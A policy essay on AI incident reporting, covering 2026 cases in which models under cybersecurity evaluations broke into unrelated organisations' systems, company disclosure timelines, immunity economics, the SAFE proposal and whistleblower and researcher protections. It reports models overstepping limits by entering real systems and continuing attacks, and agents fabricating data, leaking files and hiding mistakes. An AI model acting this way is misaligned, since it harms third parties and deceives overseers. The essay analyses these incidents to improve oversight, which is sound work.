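The Commission seems unsure how many incidents have happened. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Some of those incidents may have been too minor to report or have happened outside the EU. But the duty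 to report had applied for more than a year by then, and the regulator had not learned from it how often these models were getting out of control.

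## Could AI companies be offered immunity for reporting their own failures?

One way for regulators to learn more would be to offer AI companies what the FAA offers pilots, a promise not to punish them for failures they report. The argument for doing this has four steps:

1. The company that built a model holds the facts about how it failed.
2. Fear of liability keeps the company from sharing them.
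3. Legal protection would remove that fear.
4. Other developers would learn from the report and avoid the same failure.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed break-ins by their models between July and September 2026. None had a promise of immunity, so their disclosures are a rough test of the argument for it.

### Who noticed the break-ins, and who disclosed them

In each case, a model taking a hacking test entered the systems of at least one real organisation that had nothing to do with the test.

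Hugging Face itself detected the attack by OpenAI's models. The attack took place around 11 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It did not know whose agent it was, and neither did OpenAI when it contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day.

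Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced together what happened next from an OpenAI conference talk. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack by AI agents on its internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, which was how OpenAI learned that its models were the intruder. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

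Accounts differ on who discovered the problem. OpenAI (2026) credits its own security team, while Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. The timeline suggests that OpenAI found the attack on its own systems but learned about the other victim from Hugging Face, after nine or ten days rather than several weeks.

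OpenAI had also had a warning on 4 July, a week before the break-in, when the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the flaw the agents had used and told the software's maker, but the agents later found another way in. Incident reporting is meant to catch near misses like this outage, but probably no law required OpenAI to tell a regulator about it.

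OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old test records for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It had managed to reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

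Meta's case became public through an exclusive in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. According to Willison (2026), Google knew in July that its model had entered three companies' systems but did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal asked about it in September.

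| Company | Who noticed | How the public found out | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face; OpenAI separately found the attack on its own systems | OpenAI's announcement, 21 July | About 10 days after the break-in |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, from old records | Its own announcement, 30 July | 6 days after finding the incidents, and 3 to 4 months after the earliest |
| Meta | Unclear | Press report, then Meta's confirmation on 5 August | Unclear |
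| Google | Google, by July | A newspaper's questions, September | About 7 weeks or more after Google knew |

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, reported another case on 4 August, in which an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

### Records that nobody has read

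Immunity cannot bring in reports from a company that has not looked for its failures. AI companies have the facts in their records but may not know it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the six that had gone wrong, and some of those records dated back to April.

Pilots often realise their own mistakes within hours, and radar catches many that they miss. AI has no equivalent of radar, as Justin Philip Flores pointed out in a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay about a proposed AI reporting system. Flores wrote that the public knew nothing about these failures until the companies chose to speak. This is not quite true of Hugging Face, which announced its break-in first, but it is true of Anthropic's victims, who were unaware of the failures.

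AI has no equivalent of the radar that tracks aircraft, so a company's report is more valuable than a pilot's because there may be no other way to learn that anything happened. Companies are also less likely to report. A pilot files with NASA partly because the FAA may already have a recording of her flight, whereas an AI company that says nothing about a failed test will often avoid detection.

### Was fear the reason for silence?

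The break-ins give only weak support to the idea that fear of liability keeps companies quiet. OpenAI's case is a poor test, because its victim had already gone public and told the police. Anthropic's case is a better test, because the two organisations affected suspected nothing and Anthropic could have kept quiet. It told them three days after finding the incidents. It also published a list of precautions that could have prevented them, including closer monitoring by Anthropic itself, although a lawyer preparing to defend the company would probably have wanted to cut that list.

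In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months, according to Wheatley. Its agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. OpenAI argued that outsiders should be able to examine the evidence behind decisions about how AI advances.

But the table includes only incidents that became public, so it would omit a company that stayed silent for fear of a lawsuit. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publish. It is easier to admit a failure once a competitor has admitted a worse one, and after OpenAI's announcement, people were likely to ask other developers whether the same thing had happened to them. In its account, Anthropic explains at some length why its incidents were different from OpenAI's.

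Google gave a different reason for its silence, saying that the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because the model had harmed nobody and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google may also have worried about lawsuits, but a reporting threshold that left it no discretion would have dealt with the reason it gave.

Wei and Heim point to competition as another obstacle. AI developers are already reluctant to share technical details of their models and training data, and a useful incident report may have to include some of those details. Immunity from penalties does not address this reluctance.

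### How much a waiver is worth

The FAA can give pilots a strong incentive to report their mistakes, because it issues the certificates they need to fly and can choose not to suspend them. American AI developers need no such licence. Their main risks are lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, and a regulator cannot waive any of these.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let P be the penalty that a regulator could waive, L the company's other losses once an incident becomes known, and d the chance that it becomes known if the company says nothing. Then:

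- staying silent costs d × (P + L) on average
- reporting without immunity costs P + L
- reporting with immunity from the penalty costs L

Suppose the other losses are $20 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. The first column uses California's maximum fine of $1 million, and the second uses $600 million, roughly the largest European fine for a very large developer.

| Choice | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $600 million |
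|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $2.1 million | $62 million |
| Report without immunity | $21 million | $620 million |
| Report with immunity | $20 million | $20 million |

With the small penalty, immunity barely changes anything, and silence is still much cheaper. Reporting would cost less than silence only if the chance of discovery exceeded 95 per cent. With the large penalty, reporting with immunity is the cheapest choice as long as the chance of discovery is above about 3 per cent. A government therefore needs a severe penalty before it can get much in return for waiving it. California's penalty is not severe enough, though Europe's may be.

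The calculation leaves out that some companies will report because they think they should, or because customers punish a cover-up more than an honest mistake. A confidential report might also avoid most of the bad publicity, which would make L much smaller. But Anthropic and OpenAI could not have kept their break-ins entirely confidential, because they had to tell the victims.

Congress could reduce L directly by barring lawsuits over incidents that companies report. People who had no part in the test would then bear the cost. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. If that company had suffered a loss, immunity would have left it to pay for Anthropic's mistake. A law could avoid this by making immunity conditional on full compensation, but then it would spare the developer little more than punitive damages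 and legal fees.

One government's promise of immunity does not bind another. A federal waiver in the United States would leave a developer open to enforcement by the EU's AI Office, and it would protect the developer from state attorneys general only if Congress overrode state law.

The FAA's voluntary programmes depend on close cooperation with airlines. Wei and Heim warn that the same closeness in AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The Southwest inspections show what can go wrong when an official can forgive a company he works with every day. Some aviation programmes also include a union, but AI companies have almost no unions, so the developer and the regulator would often settle matters between themselves.

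A law granting immunity would be hard to pass in any case. Two days after Meta's confirmation, a letter to the company published by the U.S. Senate (2026) called misconfigured tests "unacceptable" and asked for federal disclosure requirements. Flores expected lawmakers and their voters to reject immunity for AI companies for much the same reason.

### Hiding a name in a small industry

NASA can conceal who sent a report because any of hundreds of thousands of pilots might have sent it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so deleting the company's name from a report may not hide its source.

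Suppose a confidential body publishes a warning that a developer's model broke into three companies during a test conducted by an outside firm. Perhaps ten developers could have sent the report. If the warning also gives the month, the type of test and the kind of company attacked, and each detail rules out half of the remaining developers, only about one is left. People at the testing firm and the three companies could identify the developer without those details.

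One American railroad left its close-call reporting system over a similar worry, even though its derailments had fallen. AI developers have more to lose, because their direct competitors would read a shared bulletin.

Analysts could wait several months before publishing, combine several incidents in one bulletin, or publish the remedy without describing the incident. That would work for some of what went wrong at Anthropic, where the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet. A bulletin could recommend checking every route to the internet before each test without identifying anyone. But Anthropic also found that its three models reacted differently to signs that a target was real. The oldest kept attacking, while the newest stopped. Naming the models in a bulletin would immediately identify the company,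 but leaving them out would lose one of the more interesting findings.

This difficulty mainly affects frontier developers. Thousands of banks, shops and hospitals use AI agents, so a bank whose agent leaked a customer's details could report it about as anonymously as a pilot can.

### What other companies learned

The last step of the argument, that other developers would learn, has the best support. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and suspended all its hacking tests as soon as it found signs of trouble. It also urged other developers to search their own records.

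The companies shared some weaknesses. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). If somebody had noticed and reported the fault in April, Irregular could have corrected it for every client, which might have prevented Meta's incident and some of Anthropic's.

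However, a public announcement set off Anthropic's review, though a private warning might have done the same. The leading developers already share information about weaknesses in their models through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Slides hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguish this from formal reporting to an authority. But a private warning puts less pressure on the company to explain itself. Fortune (2026) reports that within days of OpenAI's announcement, executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report. OpenAI has since published the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which includes a plan for better monitoring and incident response.

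### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most developed attempt to copy NASA's system, the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), offers no immunity. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft proposal for SAFE on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others wrote it as members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group formed a week earlier. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example of how confidential reports help an industry learn.

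Members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered another organisation's systems without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* and Cybersecurity Dive give the deadlines:

- As soon as possible: tell the affected organisation.
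- 72 hours: tell customers whose data the incident may have exposed.
- 4 business days: send SAFE a first confidential report.
- 30 days: publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate.
- 90 days: report on progress with repairs.

Members would also have to keep a detailed record of the incident, including the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the record to an aircraft's flight recorder.

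A company could not avoid reporting by arguing that its model thought it was in a simulation. The duty to report unauthorised access also does not depend on damage, so Google's reason for staying silent would probably not have exempted it. Anthropic would have met the deadline for a confidential report, since it published its account on the fourth business day after finding its incidents, but Google would have missed the deadline by weeks.

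But neither company would have been bound. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). This fits Wei and Heim's doubt that AI developers would support a voluntary system, though the alliance was only a week old and they may still join. SAFE was still only a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments.

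The legal objection to SAFE is that it would have companies create evidence against themselves. Under the draft, regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, and TinyFish argues that a lawyer suing a company could demand the records it had preserved under SAFE. This adds little risk for a serious break-in, because American companies generally already have to keep relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. The objection is stronger for near misses, because nobody would have sued over them and the company could otherwise have discarded the records.

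Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies "want to share". The alliance is counting on companies to share as they do in cybersecurity, where firms have long exchanged information about attacks. But those firms usually describe what an attacker did to them, whereas a developer in SAFE would be describing what its own product did to somebody else. If Congress keeps it in force, the federal law on sharing cyber threat information might block a lawsuit over some of the sharing, but not a lawsuit over the break-in itself.

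The other main objection is about who would hold the reports. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor will control SAFE, but the draft does not include an outside body like NASA, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all develop AI models, have contributed software to the alliance. A rival developer might reasonably hesitate to tell such a group about its worst failures.

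Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former UN official who wrote the CircleID essay, once filed a NASA report after clipping the corner of restricted airspace. He trusted NASA because it was public and had no commercial interest in what he told it. He wants public institutions to help design SAFE's categories before its pilot phase, but he would not give them access to confidential reports or a veto. He also argues that SAFE's lessons should be public by default, because developers outside the alliance will otherwise repeat mistakes that its members already understand. When Flores asked what leverage SAFE could have without anything like radar, Accascina conceded the point but said it would at least provide a common system of record. That record would be useful only if the companies with the most serious incidents contributed to it.

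### Narrower offers

A government could offer protection for near misses alone. Wei and Heim describe a consensus in safety research that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it harmed no one. This protection would not take away any victim's right to sue, and the regulator would give up little, because it would probably never have heard about the event otherwise. OpenAI's outage of 4 July is a good candidate. But the law would have to define near misses carefully. Google apparently considered its break-ins harmless, but the companies whose systems its model entered might not agree. One workable rule would be to protect a report only if the model never left systems that its developer had permission to use.

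The law could also protect a company's analysis but not the facts, as American law does for hospitals. After a break-in, the victim could still obtain the logs, but not the engineers' memo explaining why nobody was monitoring the system. Unlike a waiver of penalties, this addresses the risk of lawsuits, but companies would be tempted to label awkward facts as analysis. AI-4-H (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, would go further and make whole reports privileged if they comply with its rules. This could keep the facts from victims too, unless those facts were available elsewhere.

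Reduced penalties for prompt disclosure would work more like the FAA's programme for airlines. A regulator could publish a fixed discount, say three-quarters off the fine for a company that reports within 72 hours of discovering an incident and before anyone else reveals it. Anthropic could have qualified for at least part of this discount, since its victims knew nothing, but Google would not have. OpenAI could argue that it qualified, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in but did not know who was behind it. A fixed discount is easier to rely on than Europe's current rule, which sets no fixed reduction for self-reporting. Like full immunity, it has little effect where fines are small.

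Heavier penalties for concealment avoid that weakness without giving anyone immunity, and they suit incidents that outsiders can see. California requires every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to report its collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats those reports as a reliable check on the AI Incident Database, whose records of self-driving incidents come from the press and lag the events by 170 days on average. Dividing the number of reported collisions by the miles driven also gives a collision rate. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without such official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible. Careful developers may therefore want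 a duty to report for their own sake.

A penalty for concealment can backfire when no outsider witnessed the failed test, because a company can avoid the penalty by not looking for failures. If Anthropic had left its 141,006 test runs unread, it would have found no failures to conceal. The penalty would need to come with a duty to keep test records and search them, at least when another developer discloses a similar failure.

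The last option is an independent investigator modelled on the NTSB, which examines crashes but cannot punish anyone. Wei and Heim note that the NTSB lets outside experts and the companies involved take part, and that companies cooperate partly to get access to the information. American law keeps its accident reports, though not the underlying facts, out of lawsuits for damages.

OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily taken some steps towards this. OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, and Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. These reviews are more credible than a company's own account, but the companies chose the reviewers and agreed the terms with them. A public investigator could choose its own cases and demand the logs, even from a company unwilling to be reviewed.

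It would still need someone to tell it there was something to investigate. Hugging Face could have done that for OpenAI's break-in, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached could not have, because they did not know anyone had broken in.

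## How are employees and outside researchers protected when they report an AI failure?

When a model breaks into a company's systems and the company never notices, usually only the developer's staff and the outside researchers who test its models can report it. Staff who report it can lose their jobs and their shares, and the developer may sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can lose access to the model, and some risk a lawsuit over how they tested it.

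### What an employee has to lose

In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that AI companies pay their staff largely in shares that are hard to sell. Employees often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, which gives it power over them that most employers lack.

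In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

A confidentiality agreement can silence people even if no court would enforce it, because most employees don't know it is unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by Congress's audit office that found this effect.

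### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 addresses part of both complaints. Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer of frontier models may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting that it has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not make a contract that prevents such a report. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

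SB 53 covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (the definitions are also on FindLaw). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could mean a few people on the safety team or a large share of the company. For this purpose, critical safety incidents include model-weight thefts that cause only financial loss, so anyone who works on information security might be covered. The courts may have to decide who qualifies.

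Other employees have narrower protection under California's older labour law, which covers reports of any legal violation. If a developer fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, any employee can report that violation to the state, and the incident along with it.

Developers with revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses. The monthly update is a good idea because many hospital staff stop reporting when they never hear back.

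SB 53 lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but its ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose a security engineer reports an honest hunch with little behind it, and the company works out who she is. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her, and this may not be hard because so few people are allowed to use the channel. If the company then fires her, she may have no claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel as intended.

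SB 53 also doesn't protect contractors or the outside organisations that test models, and it doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. Its casualty threshold is more than 50 in a single incident, so an employee who foresees 49 deaths, or hundreds spread over many separate accidents, can't rely on it. Its definition of a catastrophic risk also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a significant danger to even one person.

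In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Tracy Rosenberg complained that the law's coverage was "winnowed down to only certain people". Her campaign group, Oakland Privacy, had supported an early draft. "Illusion" seems too strong, since the law protects some employees who report dangers that aren't illegal, which California did not do before. The state's fine for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000. The main deterrent is that the employee can sue for damages and ask a judge to block the retaliation while the case continues.

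### The European directive

*Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024) applies the European Union's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the AI Act. The ban on retaliation has covered these reports only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Before that, someone whose report concerned only the AI Act had to rely on the AI Office to keep their name secret.

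The AI Office runs an online reporting channel for anyone with a professional connection to a company it supervises, including employees, contractors and suppliers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an encrypted inbox where the office can ask anonymous reporters questions and they can answer. This removes much of the usual difficulty of following up on anonymous reports, as long as the reporter keeps checking the inbox.

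According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office also commits to confirming receipt within seven working days, saying within 14 whether the case is within its powers, and reporting within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done.

An American engineer can use the channel but may not be protected from dismissal. According to AIWI, a non-profit that advises AI whistleblowers, the directive protects people whose contracts fall under EU law. Most frontier developers are American, so many of the people with the most to report would rely on secrecy alone.

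The channel also accepts a wider range of reports than the law clearly protects. People can use it to report activities that might endanger health or public trust, but Article 87 extends the directive only to infringements of the Act. To be protected, an employee worried about a dangerous experiment that the Act permits would have to find another European rule that the experiment broke, for example on product safety or privacy.

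### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill from the Republican Chuck Grassley and five other senators, would protect current and former employees and contractors across the whole industry. It covers reports of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

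The third category has no minimum number of deaths and does not require anyone to have broken a law. A worker who suffers retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, and the company could not use an employment contract to force her into private arbitration.

The bill is still only a proposal. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker, showed in June 2026 that it had not moved since the Senate sent it to a committee in May 2025. Also in June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. (They credit the amendment with adding contractors, but the original bill already covers them.)

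Koch and Sayidali also worked on the most detailed critique of the bill, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The paper supports the bill but objects to the words "failure to appropriately respond". A worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. The paper also recommends that the bill name the loss of shares as a form of retaliation, protect workers whose visas depend on their employer, and cover violations of state AI laws. Under the current wording, a researcher who tells California's attorney general that her employer has broken SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection.

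The bill also does less than SB 53 about confidentiality agreements. It would stop a company from using one to take away a whistleblower's rights, but would not penalise the company for writing it. Financial regulation does both. Under Rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission can fine a company for imposing an agreement that impedes reporting, whether or not it silences anyone, and one such fine was $18 million. Penalising AI companies in the same way would help employees who are still deciding whether to speak, which is when these agreements have most of their effect.

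The draft Great American AI Act, a rival proposal, could leave some employees with less protection than they have now. It would protect only reports of violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. For three years, it would also override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees in California would lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law, and the federal act would provide no equivalent.

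| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic ones, and only for covered employees | Not clearly | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Going to the press | Not expressly | In limited circumstances | No |
| Outside testers whom the developer does not pay | No | Only with a work-related connection | No |

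### Why a whistleblower law is not an incident reporting system

A whistleblower usually accuses someone of wrongdoing or of ignoring a danger. She complains to somebody who can force a change, and her legal protection depends on whether she had good grounds. A routine incident report accuses nobody. For example, a pilot who misread a chart describes what happened so that analysts can see whether other pilots are doing the same. Asking whether she reasonably believed the public was in danger would make no sense. Wei and Heim exclude whistleblowing from their review of incident reporting.

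The difference matters most when the reporter made the mistake. Suppose an engineer sets up a hacking test and forgets to close a connection to the internet. The model gets into a shop's server and copies a customer list. She tells her manager the next morning.

SB 53 probably does not protect her report, because a copied customer list falls far short of a catastrophe. The older labour law might protect her if she reasonably believed that the break-in was illegal, but only against punishment for reporting it. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Leaving the connection open could be such a reason. The federal bill would not change this much, since it takes its burden of proof from an existing law that protects airline workers who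 report safety problems.

Whistleblower laws deliberately don't protect employees from discipline for mistakes they report themselves. If they did, an employee facing dismissal for serious misconduct could save her job by confessing. As a result, these laws do little to encourage reports like the engineer's, which the misconfigured tests of 2026 suggest are among the most useful an AI company could get. In aviation and the railways, getting such reports required a separate promise from employers not to punish the people who made them, with exceptions for recklessness. An AI company could make the same promise in its staff rules without waiting for Congress.

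Even when an employee has done nothing wrong, the outcome can depend on the employer's motive, which is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Her former colleagues can't tell who is right, so some may avoid raising concerns whether or not the firing was retaliation.

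### What outside researchers risk

Some outside researchers test models at a developer's invitation, often as employees of a specialist organisation. Others use an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave. Both groups depend on access that the developer controls. Their research is useful because they try to get dangerous or abusive answers out of a model, but doing so often breaks its terms of use, so a researcher can lose her account in the middle of a project.

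An outside researcher may also worry about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers and lets victims sue. In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and testing a chatbot for racial bias may not count as security research. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material, including software. It has an exemption for security research, but in 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to add one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office thought the main obstacle to such research was the companies' control of accounts, which a copyright exemption could not remove.

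Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make two promises. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing security flaws. Those rules typically require researchers to tell the company before publishing, leave other people's data alone and do no more damage than the test needs.

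The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker by reading their prompts, so the proposal suggests having universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or letting researchers who lose their accounts appeal to an independent reviewer.

A few companies had already partly met the first promise in 2024. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial testing if the researcher disclosed the results properly. Anthropic and Meta protected some security research but kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That condition makes the protection much less valuable, because a researcher needs it most when the company is angry about what she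 found.

These terms mostly covered lawsuits, and researchers' accounts remain less well protected. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that independent researchers still risked losing access or being sued, with "no company offering them real protection". They accept that breaking the terms of use can be a fair reason to remove someone's access, but they worry that a developer can use the same terms against a researcher who finds something inconvenient.

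*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. Three months later California enacted SB 53, which protects whistleblowers but does not include a safe harbour for outside evaluators.

### Testers who work for somebody else

Neither safe harbour fully protects invited testers. A researcher might work at a non-profit that tests a model before release as the developer's unpaid partner, and notice that the developer has published only the favourable results. The developer can't fire her, but it can end the partnership, and her employer may then decide that it can't keep her.

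The proposed federal Act would probably not protect outside researchers, because it defines an employer as somebody who pays the worker. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence that person's work under a written contract, whether or not it pays them. There is a precedent in federal law, which already protects government contractors' staff who report wrongdoing, although the government doesn't employ them.

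Such a definition can exclude many workers, as it did under an earlier law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected people who reported fraud at publicly listed companies. The Department of Labor read the Act narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress amended the Act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered the employees of a listed company's contractors.

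A written agreement would still not protect someone who tests a model from an ordinary account, because that person has agreed only to the terms of use.

### Could anyone claim to be a researcher?

AI companies can object that a safe harbour would give criminals an excuse. Someone who asks a model how to make a nerve agent can claim to be testing its safeguards, and a company that has promised not to close researchers' accounts might have to let them continue.

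The reply is that protection depends on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Someone who keeps the instructions and tells nobody has not followed the disclosure rules, so the company can still sue them and the police can still arrest them. This answers the objection well for lawsuits, because a court decides afterwards, when it can see whether the person reported anything.

It works less well for accounts. A company has to decide within minutes whether to cut off somebody who seems to be designing a weapon, and a careful researcher may have typed the same words as someone planning an attack. Independent appeals help the researcher regain access, but by then she has lost days or weeks of work. Vetting people beforehand is better for the most dangerous subjects because the company already knows who is asking. However, it favours people at well-known universities over unaffiliated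 hobbyists, who may be just as good at finding flaws.

It seems reasonable to ask researchers for more proof of their credentials when their tests are more dangerous. Testing whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women poses almost no risk, so a company could, without checking the researcher's credentials, promise not to restrict her account. Someone probing a model's knowledge of nerve agents should expect to register first.

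### Users and people harmed

Most people who report bad advice from a chatbot don't risk losing a job or a research project by doing so. They need somewhere to send the report, some privacy, and a reply.

Reports from the public can add to what professionals see. In one emergency-department study that Wei and Heim describe, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and their families helped identify others. China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, although few users will see anything that meets the definition.

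Users in Europe can complain to the EU's AI Office about an AI system, but they have little privacy when they do. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, they must provide their name and contact details, which the office uses to check that they are entitled to complain, and only people with a professional connection to the company can stay anonymous. A user might have to describe a conversation about self-harm or an illness to explain what went wrong, and some will prefer not to complain.

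The complaint form also doesn't cover the duties that apply to general-purpose models, such as the duty to report serious incidents. Companies that build products on a model can complain about breaches of those duties through another channel, but they must give their names there too, and the developer may be allowed to read the file when it defends itself. A small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on. An ordinary user who suspects that a developer has hidden a serious incident can't use any of the three forms.

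Reporters' need for an answer is probably the easiest of the three to meet. SB 53 requires developers to update employees every month on reports they make internally, but it doesn't require updates for users who complain to the company. A developer could at least tell the user whether it reproduced the fault and whether it changed anything, without revealing how the model works.

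## How many AI incident reports would there be, and who could read them?

A developer can reply to every user who reports a fault only while there are few reports. Public collections of AI incidents are still small. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). It had added 109 from February to April and 108 from November to January. The nine-month total of 365 is smaller than the number of reports NASA's aviation reporting system received on an average working day in 2023.

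The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection, *AIM*, which listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Software compiles the list from news articles and writes the summaries and labels.

### Why the counts follow the news

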